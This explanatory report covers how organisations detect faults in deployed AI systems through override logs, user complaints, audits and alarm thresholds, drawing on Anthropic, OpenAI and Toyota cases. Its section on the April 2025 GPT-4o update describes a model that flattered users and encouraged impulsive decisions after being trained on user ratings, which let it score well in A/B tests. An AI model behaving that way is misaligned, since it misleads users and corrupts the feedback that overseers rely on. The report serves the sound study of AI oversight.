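A count of overrides alone can't distinguish a failing system from a stricter clerk or a new policy, so the record has to include more, starting with the outputs that people accepted. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes eight standard fields for each exchange between an expert and an AI system: the task, the AI's conclusion, its justification, the level of risk, two scores for agreement with policy and evidence, whether the expert overrode the conclusion, and the corrected version. In that design, another AI model assigns the scores, and a medium or low score prompts the expert to review the output. If nobody had a reason to examine an output, its acceptance is little evidence that it was correct, so the insurer should record "reviewed and accepted" separately from "not reviewed".

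The reason for an override is the most useful field and the hardest to collect. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined overrides at two Saudi Arabian hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them, and for another 43.3% chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the decision. Of the few free-text entries, 68% were nonsense, such as a single letter or "CCCC". A short list of choices might work better if it separates "the output is wrong" from "the output is right, but I'm doing something else". When people write meaningful comments, software can help to read them. *Why do users override alerts?* describes using a language model to summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts at Vanderbilt.

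Recording which person made each override, under a code if necessary, shows whether a rise comes from many reviewers or one. For example, if one clerk overrides 2% of claims and another overrides 9%, and they handle equal numbers, their joint rate is 5.5%. It rises to 9% in a week when the stricter clerk covers for the other. Keeping this record may also change how reviewers behave, because De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people accountable reduced automation bias. The insurer should therefore expect a new baseline override rate after introducing it.

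The *segment* should include the system's main inputs, as well as the office and type of claim. In Allegheny, that would have recorded the false zeros alongside the overrides. The *time* should come with the versions of the system and rules in force, so that an analyst can tell a software update from something like the end of a masking policy. Tempest-Walters recommends stamping each record with the version of the policy and evidence used to score it.

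The insurer can use the *later outcome* of each claim to measure how well its clerks override. When labels arrive after 60 days, it can calculate what share of wrong and right outputs each clerk overrode, which gives h and f for two months ago. Some labels will be missing or distorted because the override changed what happened to the claim. To check whether the clerks have changed since, the insurer can test them on old claims, some with deliberately wrong classifications. About 80 wrong classifications would be enough to measure a 30% catch rate to within ten percentage points, and the insurer could then correct them before they reached a customer.

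## Complaints from users

A clerk who overrides a classification judges a specific output and replaces it, but a customer who complains may do neither. Some customers identify a mistake, such as a refusal that contradicts the policy. Others say only that a letter was cold or that the service has got worse, and nobody can mark those complaints right or wrong. The insurer also knows how many classifications its clerks reviewed, but not how many customers noticed a problem and didn't complain.

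Most users don't complain. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied 372 users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, over nine weeks. Users could give any answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they rated only about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and that figure includes praise. The researchers also looked for dissatisfaction in what users typed next, which they could do in the two thirds of conversations that had more than one message. About 0.2% of turns were extremely negative.

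Complaints are even less likely when nobody reads the output. A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive work, but in an automated pipeline it may stay hidden until "3 tasks downstream".

Complaints can track faults if the share of affected people who complain stays the same. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) makes this assumption about cars. Each complaint represents a larger number of unreported failures, so more complaints normally mean more failures, unless something else has made people more likely to complain.

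### More complaints without a new fault

Publicity can increase the number of complaints. In August 2009, a Toyota-built Lexus crashed near San Diego, killing four people. Toyota recalled cars in October because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, and Congress held hearings early in 2010. NHTSA received more than 65,000 complaints about cars in 2010, compared with about 38,000 in 2009.

Two details suggested that cars were not suddenly failing more often. Complaints about other manufacturers and about problems unrelated to acceleration also rose, and many of the incidents were old. Over the previous decade, people had filed 64% of complaints within a month of the incident. In early 2010, only 42% of complaints about unintended acceleration came that soon, and 26% concerned incidents more than a year old.

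Some of the cars did have faults, and Toyota recalled more than seven million for trapped or sticking pedals. NHTSA and NASA also looked for an electronic cause of the serious incidents and found none. The number of complaints in early 2010 was a poor guide to how often cars were failing, but NHTSA still found individual complaints valuable for learning what had happened.

News coverage can also change what people experience. In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the side-effect reports sent to the national monitoring centre. There were 6 a month before any coverage, about 25 a month while newspapers covered the switch, and 79 a month while television covered it. Reports fell back to about the original level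 after each wave of coverage, a pattern that a constant fault in the drug would be unlikely to produce. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect harm develop symptoms or blame the drug for ordinary ones.

A visible change can also increase complaints. *The Nocebo Effect* describes a thyroid medicine in New Zealand that was given a new colour, size and taste while its active ingredient stayed the same. Reports of side effects rose from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months. The inert ingredients had changed, so a few patients may have had real reactions, but these could hardly explain a hundred times as many reports.

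The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* describes a popular Reddit post claiming that Claude had been "dumbed down". Many users agreed, but Anthropic said it had changed nothing. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so anyone who has just had a bad answer may find such a post convincing.

OpenAI investigated a similar wave of complaints after it launched a new model for its coding tool Codex in September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports several small faults and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a summary, and tests confirmed that performance falls with each summary. As people's use of Codex changed, a growing share of sessions included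 a summary, so users could get worse results from an unchanged model.

Counts also rise with the number of users, so the insurer should chart complaints per thousand claims.

### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

Complaints that a model has got worse often prove unfounded, but the software developer Simon Willison noted an exception on 30 August 2025. His post *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) reported Anthropic's confirmation that a faulty update had degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that the company later found.

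| Fault | Began | Symptoms | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers | From 4 September |
| A wrong setting corrupted the choice of tokens | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| A compiler bug disrupted the search for the most probable tokens | 26 August | Answers that were good on one attempt and bad on the next | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

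The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some users got one bad answer after another while others got none. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one misrouted message.

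The token-selection fault had a longer history. Anthropic's models pick each token from the most probable ones, and the many chips running a model must all use the same set. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable token sometimes vanished because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens. Without the workaround, that method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

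#### How many extra complaints to expect

Anthropic says that early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. To illustrate why with invented figures, suppose 1 in 1,000 normal answers and 1 in 50 faulty ones draw a complaint.

| Share of answers that are faulty | Complaints per million answers | Change from baseline | Share of complaints due to faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
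| 0% | 1,000 | None | 0% |
| 0.8% | 992 + 160 = 1,152 (rounded) | Up 15% | 14% |
| 16% | 840 + 3,200 = 4,040 | Four times as many | 79% |

If a system gives a million answers a day and complaints are independent, a 15% rise in complaints would be nearly five standard deviations and would stand out on the first day. But outages, weekends and popular posts affect many people at once. If they make the daily count vary by 10%, the same rise is only 1.5 standard deviations. A CUSUM could detect a lasting 15% rise in about six days, provided that days with high counts don't come in runs, but publicity tends to cause such runs. The imaginary insurer, with 2,000 claims a day, would see complaints rise from about 60 a month to 69 and could easily miss the change.

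Sorting complaints by server would make the fault obvious, because the 8,000 misrouted answers would draw 160 complaints instead of the usual 8. Anthropic had no clear way to connect reports with its recent changes. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports looked like random deterioration. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately link them to that day's routing change because the change seemed routine.

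#### Why testing missed the faults

Anthropic relied heavily on benchmarks, but Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer could be right despite a corrupted token. The company also did not run its quality tests continuously on the systems that served customers. Continuous testing might still have missed the early routing fault. If 0.8% of requests are faulty, the score on a 500-question test falls by at most 0.8 percentage points on average, while chance alone gives a model that gets 80% right a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

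The token-selection bug was also hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour depended on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Privacy rules also limited the search. Anthropic restricts when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. A report sent through the product could therefore give engineers an example to study, while an angry post elsewhere might give them only an opinion. The restriction protects users, and weakening it to speed up debugging would be a serious loss.

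In its status notice *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping to identify and isolate the bugs. After engineers found the token-selection fault in Haiku 3.5, they noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern and reversed the update for that model too.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic received another long run of complaints, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes to the product around the model.

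| Change | Began | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Faster but less thorough work |
| Old reasoning deleted to speed up resumed sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive behaviour |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

Only the deletion of old reasoning was an ordinary software bug. Anthropic meant to delete it once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but the software kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic lowered the effort setting deliberately and announced the change to users. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and it later called the change the wrong trade-off. Complaints about the lower setting showed that users valued quality more than the company had assumed.

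Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from most employees, and the bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle. The instruction to write shorter messages had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. A small drop in one of many tests could be chance, but the same drop in two models is stronger evidence of a real effect.

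#### Good and bad evidence in the complaints

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, published one of the most detailed complaints on 2 April, a week after the deletion bug began. She analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool uses, and found that Claude was stopping early more often and doing less research before editing code (VentureBeat, 2026). These symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic later confirmed.

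But Laurenzo dated the decline to February, before any of the three changes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that a February update had hidden the model's reasoning without reducing it. That could have distorted Laurenzo's estimate of how much the model was reasoning, but it would not explain why Claude was stopping early.

The most popular evidence was much weaker. On 12 April, the BridgeBench benchmark showed Opus 4.6 falling from 83.3% to 68.3%, and its operators presented this as proof of a decline. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six shared tasks, the score had fallen by only 2.2 points. The timing also did not match the known problems, since Anthropic had already reversed the first change and fixed the bug, and the third change had not begun.

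Other events made the complaints harder to interpret. On 26 March, the day the deletion bug appeared, Anthropic announced that users would reach their session limits faster at busy times. The bug probably also used up those limits faster, because it made the system reprocess more text. A user who complained about running out could have been describing the policy, the bug or both. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) also reports several outages.

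Users suspected that Anthropic was secretly weakening its models to save computing power, which the company denied. Nolan reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, although the company denies that it lacked transparency. Anthropic may well be right that it did not weaken the models, but that would not show that the product worked as well as before.

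#### What had changed since 2025

After the server faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating feedback. In 2026, it could immediately confirm that its servers and programming interface were working properly, which it could not do the year before. The new tests may have helped, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

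This time the faults were in a part of the system that those promises barely covered. Otherwise, the two episodes were very similar. In both, three overlapping problems affected different groups at different times, the first complaints looked like normal variation, and the existing tests found nothing. The routing fault had lasted 30 days before Anthropic began to repair it, and the lower effort setting lasted 34 days. The deletion bug took 15 days to fix, and the short-message instruction took four.

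Anthropic has since promised to have more employees use the public version of Claude Code, to run broad tests on each model for every change to its instructions, and to introduce risky changes gradually. OpenAI had moved all its employees to the public Codex setup in October 2025 for the same reason.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

Users may also not complain about a fault because they like it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

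OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, and its standard evaluations generally looked good (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). It also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) that users given the update preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily.

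Some expert testers, however, said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed employees, report stronger concerns, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease.

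The A/B test results were less independent of the training than they looked. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI also uses such ratings to judge A/B tests. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so a model trained to earn good ratings can do well in the test without becoming more useful. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it gave too much weight to short-term feedback. Training a model on users' reactions makes those reactions less reliable as a warning, just as training on overrides does for overrides.

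Users complained immediately after the release. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. Detection took two days instead of weeks, probably because the update reached all users at once and a single screenshot could show the problem.

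The earlier version, from late March, had a similar fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. If the March version was the baseline, the comparison could show only that the April version was worse. An early sign came in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. A count of complaints would have missed these emails because they were praise.

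OpenAI now calls the release the wrong decision and says it will let qualitative concerns block a launch. The testers may be less reliable than they look in hindsight, since OpenAI has not said how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. But their unease was reason enough to test for sycophancy before release. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and running one would have taken little effort compared with withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of users.

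### Which complaints deserve attention

*Persistence* was a useful signal in Anthropic's 2025 case, where the company opened an investigation because reports continued and became more frequent. A rise caused by a news story usually fades with the coverage, as the venlafaxine reports did. But publicity can last for months, and people may keep complaining after a problem is fixed. The insurer should ask when each problem happened and chart complaints by both that date and the date they arrived.

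*Specific examples* are more useful than many vague complaints. In the invented case with 0.8% faulty answers, suppose a fifth of the complaints about faulty answers mention foreign characters, compared with 1 in 10,000 other complaints. The insurer would then receive about 32 complaints mentioning foreign characters per million answers instead of 0.1, while total complaints would rise by only 15%. Similarly, hospital override comments revealed broken rules through their wording, not their number. An example also gives engineers something to reproduce. Anthropic says that user feedback and reproducible examples posted by users ultimately allowed it to find the 2026 problems. Details are weaker evidence once they are widely known, because people may copy them. Reports of suicidal thoughts on venlafaxine rose from 0.4 a month to 24 after television bulletins mentioned them.

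Complaints can point to their cause when they match a known change in both timing and the users affected. Timing alone is weak evidence when a company changes something every day, because any rise in complaints will then follow some change. The evidence is much stronger if complaints rise only among people who received the change. OpenAI's improved feedback tool for Codex makes that comparison possible by recording which hardware produced each reported answer.

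The insurer could make the comparison easier by giving an update to a random half of its offices without announcing it. A news story about unfair refusals should raise complaints by about the same proportion in both groups, whereas a fault in the update would raise them only in the offices running the new version.

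## From a signal to a decision

When an alert appears, someone has to decide whether to investigate, switch the system off or wait. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear what to do after a monitor detects an anomaly. Solozobov proposes a score for how much evidence a team has while labels are missing, but each team still has to decide what action each score should lead to. The insurer therefore needs its own rule, based on how likely a fault is and how much harm it would do.

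### Weighing several signals together

In the earlier example, one alarm raised the probability of a fault from 2% to about 27%. Suppose a second alarm goes off in the same week. It also catches 90% of faults and goes off in 5% of healthy weeks, so its likelihood ratio is also 18. If the two alarms are independent, the insurer can multiply the ratios. The odds of a fault rise from 18:49 to 324:49, a probability of 87%. Over 1,000 weeks, both alarms would go off in about 16 of the 20 faulty weeks and in only two or three of the 980 healthy ones.

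A chart that raises no alarm is also evidence. If the second alarm stays silent, which happens in 10% of faulty weeks and 95% of healthy ones, the probability of a fault falls from 27% to about 4%. An analyst who checks six charts and reports only the two that changed therefore omits evidence.

However, a quiet chart counts against a fault only if that fault would have moved it. Confidence scores don't react to a change in the policy rules, so their silence is no reason to doubt clerks who suspect one. Solozobov cites a benchmark of more than 2,700 experimental configurations in which no single drift detector was best for every type and speed of drift. The combination of signals that move can suggest where to look first:

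| What moves | What stays level | Possible cause | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and mix of outputs | Overrides and complaints | Different claims, as after a storm | Compare the types of claim with last month's |
| Overrides | Confidence and mix of outputs | New policy rules or stricter clerks | Give clerks old claims with known answers |
| Complaints | Everything else | Publicity, or errors that clerks can't see | Ask when each problem happened |
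| Confidence, upwards, in one segment | Overrides | Missing information, such as a lost page | Compare the scans with the original forms |

### Alarms with a shared cause

Two alarms are less convincing if the same harmless event can set off both. Over a holiday, for example, customers may file different kinds of claim, which changes the mix of outputs, while the few clerks on duty are tired and override more correct classifications.

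Suppose 4% of weeks, about two a year, contain such a holiday, and each alarm goes off in 80% of healthy holiday weeks. If each alarm's overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, it goes off in about 1.9% of the other healthy weeks. Both alarms then go off in 2.6% of healthy weeks, ten times as often as if they were independent. The second alarm now raises the probability of a fault from 27% to only 39%.

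Checking whether it is a holiday week recovers most of the lost information. If the alarms catch 90% of faults in both holiday and other weeks, two alarms raise the probability of a fault from 2% to only 2.5% in a holiday week, but to 98% in any other week. Outside holiday weeks, even a single alarm raises it to about 50%.

The insurer won't always know what its alarms have in common, but it can count how often they are wrong at the same time. Independent alarms of this quality would give a joint false alarm about once in eight years, while the alarms in the holiday example give more than one a year. Two joint false alarms within a couple of years are therefore a good reason to look for a shared cause. Two charts calculated from the same confidence scores are likely to give false alarms together, so it is better to pair either one with a chart of overrides.

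### Checking an alarm

Suppose the override rate rises from its usual 5.5% to 7% for a week. On 14,000 claims, that is 210 extra overrides. The insurer can run the checks that take minutes first and the ones that take days last.

The measurement may be wrong. A new screen might record each correction twice, or show clerks only the more doubtful claims. An analyst can compare the number of claims in the log with the number in the payment system, then open 20 of the recorded overrides to check whether they happened.

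If the measurement is sound, the insurer should next look at a dated list of recent changes. The list should cover the model, its instructions, the servers, the forms, the policy rules and the staff, along with outside events such as storms and news stories. It must also include changes that seemed routine, since Anthropic at first overlooked a routine server change that had made a fault much worse. The insurer should save the logs and the current version of the system before anyone alters it, because changes may destroy evidence the insurer needs.

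The insurer can then narrow the search by breaking the rise down by segment. If the 210 extra overrides are spread evenly, the rate rises by 1.5 percentage points everywhere, which would fit a new rule or a general change in the clerks' habits. If they all come from 10 of the 200 segments, the rate there jumps from 5.5% to 35.5%, and the insurer can look for what those segments share. Starting with segments that match a known change is safest, because searching them all will turn up clusters that arose by chance.

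### Labelling a fresh random sample

None of these checks shows whether the system is making more mistakes. To find out, the insurer needs experts to label a random sample of all new claims. The experts should not see the system's answers first, because automation bias could lead them to agree with its mistakes.

The necessary sample size depends on the error rates the insurer wants to tell apart. Suppose it wants a limit that a healthy system, with a 2% error rate, exceeds only 5% of the time, and a system with a 4% error rate exceeds 90% of the time. If the measured rate is roughly normally distributed, the limit has to be 1.645 standard deviations above 2% and 1.28 standard deviations below 4%. For a sample of n claims, those standard deviations are √(0.02 × 0.98/n), or 0.14/√n, and √(0.04 × 0.96/n), or 0.196/√n. The two distances have to add up to the gap of 0.02:

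(1.645 × 0.14 + 1.28 × 0.196)/√n = 0.02

This gives an n of about 580. At five minutes per claim, the work would take 48 hours, or one day for six people. The next table gives exact results for other sample sizes, with the limit set so that a healthy system reaches it about 5% of the time.

| Claims labelled | Errors that trigger an alert | Chance of an alert at a 4% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 37% |
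| 200 | 8 | 55% |
| 500 | 16 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 98% |

An audit of 100 claims is more likely to miss a doubling of the error rate than to detect it, so finding no increase in such a small audit is weak evidence that the rate hasn't doubled. A larger increase takes far fewer claims to detect than a doubling does. About 70 are enough to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 2%.

The number of errors is more informative than whether it passed the limit. In a sample of 500, finding 20 errors is about 53 times as probable at the doubled rate as at the healthy one, while finding 16 is only three times as probable. If one alarm had already raised the probability of a doubled error rate to 27%, 20 errors would raise it to 95% and 16 errors to 53%. Ten errors would lower it to 1.5%.

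These figures assume the insurer already knows its healthy error rate. If it has to measure that rate as well, it needs about 1,240 labelled claims from each period, healthy and suspect.

### Reproducing the failure and comparing versions

The audit can show that errors have increased, but finding the cause usually requires making the system fail again. Engineers should resubmit the misclassified claims on the same servers and with the same settings that customers use. One correct result doesn't rule out an intermittent fault. If a fault appears in 10% of attempts, engineers need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

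If the insurer still has the previous version, it can run the same recent claims through both and needs to label only those on which they disagree. Suppose the old version is wrong on 2% of the claims and the new one on 4%, including 1.5% that both get wrong. Then the new version alone is wrong on 2.5% and the old version alone on 0.5%. If the two versions give the same answer whenever both are wrong, they disagree on 3% of claims, and the old version is right in five out of six disagreements.

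An expert who labels 20 disagreements, which would come from about 670 claims, has a 90% chance of finding at least 15 in the old version's favour. If both versions were equally good, 15 or more would favour the old version only 2% of the time. A random audit would need 580 labels to do the same job.

Comparing the versions before and after an update tests only whether the update caused the problem. If the policy rules have changed, both versions will make the same new mistakes. Finding no difference between them rules out the update as the cause, but doesn't show whether the system is working.

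### Thresholds that depend on possible harm

These checks take time, and a fault may do damage while they run. Let p be the probability of a fault, L the harm that a pause would prevent and C the loss the pause would cause. Pausing is worthwhile if pL is greater than C, that is, if p is greater than C/L.

Suppose the checks take three days and clerks could handle the 6,000 claims in that time without the system for an extra $5 each, or $30,000. The harms in the table are invented, but they show how far the threshold can move:

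| Suspected fault | Harm in three days | Pause if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled error rate on routine claims (120 extra mistakes at $100 each) | $12,000 | Never worthwhile |
| Refusing emergency housing after fires | $100,000 | 30% |
| Refusing urgent medical treatment | $5 million | 0.6% |

For routine claims, pausing the system costs more than the fault, so the insurer can keep it running while investigating or waiting for labels. For emergency housing, one alarm (27%) is just below the threshold and two independent alarms (87%) are well above it.

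For urgent treatment, however, the insurer should pause the system after a single confirmed report, before running any statistical test. Suppose a doctor forwards a letter refusing treatment to a patient with a stroke, and the file confirms that the system refused it. Even if only one such report in ten reflected a fault that would recur, that 10% chance would be far above the 0.6% threshold. If the harm were a tenth as large as estimated, the threshold would still be only 6%.

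A narrower response lowers the threshold further. If emergency housing accounts for 1% of claims, sending only those claims to clerks costs $300 and is worthwhile if the probability of a fault is at least 0.3%. Restoring the previous version may also be cheap, but it helps only if the update caused the fault.

The decision to pause a system should take into account the harm a pause could do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, where the risks include delayed diagnoses as well as missed findings. Switching off such a tool could also delay diagnoses. If clerks working alone make more mistakes than the insurer's system, pausing the system could be harmful even when it has a fault.

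Someone also needs the authority to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means to do so. They distinguish between overseers who correct or stop individual outputs, overseers who study the system over weeks and retrain it, and compliance staff who enforce legal and contractual duties. The insurer could let any clerk immediately suspend automatic refusals of urgent treatment, and leave the decision to retrain the model to the people who have seen the wider data.

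### When a signal creates a legal duty

The law can require action before anyone has proved a fault. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems, and Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to monitor them. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation with "reason to consider" that using a system as instructed may present a risk must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, providers must report a serious incident once they establish that the system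 caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must also inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the search for the cause, which may include restoring an old version. The start date of Articles 72 and 73 is less clear. The amending regulation leaves them at the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, but Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* applies the postponed dates to incident reporting, perhaps because the rules that define high-risk systems start then. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's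 RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to report within 72 hours.

### The case against acting quickly

A low threshold produces many false alarms, and each one takes up time staff could spend on real faults. If the insurer monitors six independent signals, each with a 5% weekly false-alarm rate, at least one goes off in 26% of weeks without a fault, or about 14 weeks a year. Solozobov argues that monitors that flag every change in the data as a decline in performance erode trust and can lead to needless retraining. A needless rollback removes whatever the update had improved and changes the system in the middle of the investigation.

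Alarm fatigue can cause staff to find fewer faults with a sensitive threshold than with a stricter one. In the earlier example, the sensitive threshold caught 90% of faults and raised alarms in 5% of healthy weeks, while the stricter one caught 70% and raised alarms in 1%. If staff investigate every alarm from the stricter threshold but have learned to dismiss half of those from the sensitive one, they find 70% of faults with the stricter threshold and only 45% with the sensitive one.

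It is uncertain how quickly monitoring staff tire of false alarms. The best figures are for people in similar positions, such as the doctors who dismissed most prescription warnings and the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on. An engineer who investigates alerts full-time may stay attentive longer than a doctor interrupted during a consultation. But the volume of work is a problem even for attentive people. Rao and colleagues cite the concern that human monitors may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. Gaube and colleagues add that human oversight can introduce its own errors and biases.

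These objections are good reasons not to pause a system for every shift in its outputs. They are much weaker against a low alarm threshold for severe harm, because credible reports of severe harm should be rare enough for staff to read each one. The insurer can send mild alerts to a weekly review and interrupt people only for severe ones. It should also record what each alarm led to, so it can remove or adjust alarms that repeatedly lead to nothing.

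### What silence shows

In the earlier example, a week without an alarm lowered the probability of a fault from 2% to about 0.2%. That calculation assumed a monitor that catches 90% of all faults. Suppose instead that half of all faults are of kinds the monitor can't detect, such as confident errors after a rule change, and that it catches 90% of the others. Over 1,000 weeks, 11 of the 20 faulty weeks would pass without an alarm, along with 931 healthy ones. A week without an alarm would therefore lower the probability of a fault only from 2% to about 1.2%.

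The problem grows with time because the insurer repairs the faults its monitor reveals, so those that persist for years will mostly be ones it can't reveal. Fraudsters also try to stay unnoticed. Solozobov points out that they adapt their methods while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate transactions, which leaves an input monitor with nothing to detect.

The absence of warnings is even less informative when labels are old. Solozobov's evidence score reflects how complete, fresh, reliable and representative a team's information is. In simulations with delayed labels, the score fell throughout the delay even when there was no drift. After 60 days, it was 0.418 without drift and 0.242 with concept drift.

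An alarm may also be silent because it has stopped working. An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate should go off two or three times a year in a healthy system. The chance of no false alarms is 7% over one year and 0.5% over two, so two quiet years suggest that the alarm is broken or that its false-alarm rate is much lower than the insurer thinks. The insurer can find out sooner by feeding the monitor a copy of old data with artificial errors added and checking whether an alert reaches the right person.

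The absence of an alert is more misleading when reviewers have stopped checking, because their falling override rate looks like an improvement and never crosses an upper limit. The test with deliberately wrong classifications or an audit of the claims they accepted can reveal the problem.

Random audits are necessary because they don't depend on the system, a clerk or a customer flagging a problem. They include claims that the system classified with high confidence and the clerk accepted, which no alert would pick out. The auditor imagined earlier, who checks 20 random claims a day, would need 29 days to collect the 580 labels required to tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one. By then a doubled error rate would have caused 1,160 extra mistakes, compared with 2,400 by the time the first ordinary labels arrived.

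Random audits are much worse at finding rare errors. If 580 random claims contain no wrongful refusal of urgent treatment, the insurer can be 95% confident only that such refusals make up less than about 0.5% of all claims. That could still mean ten wrongful refusals a day. Because this error is so serious, a person should check every refusal of urgent treatment before it takes effect.
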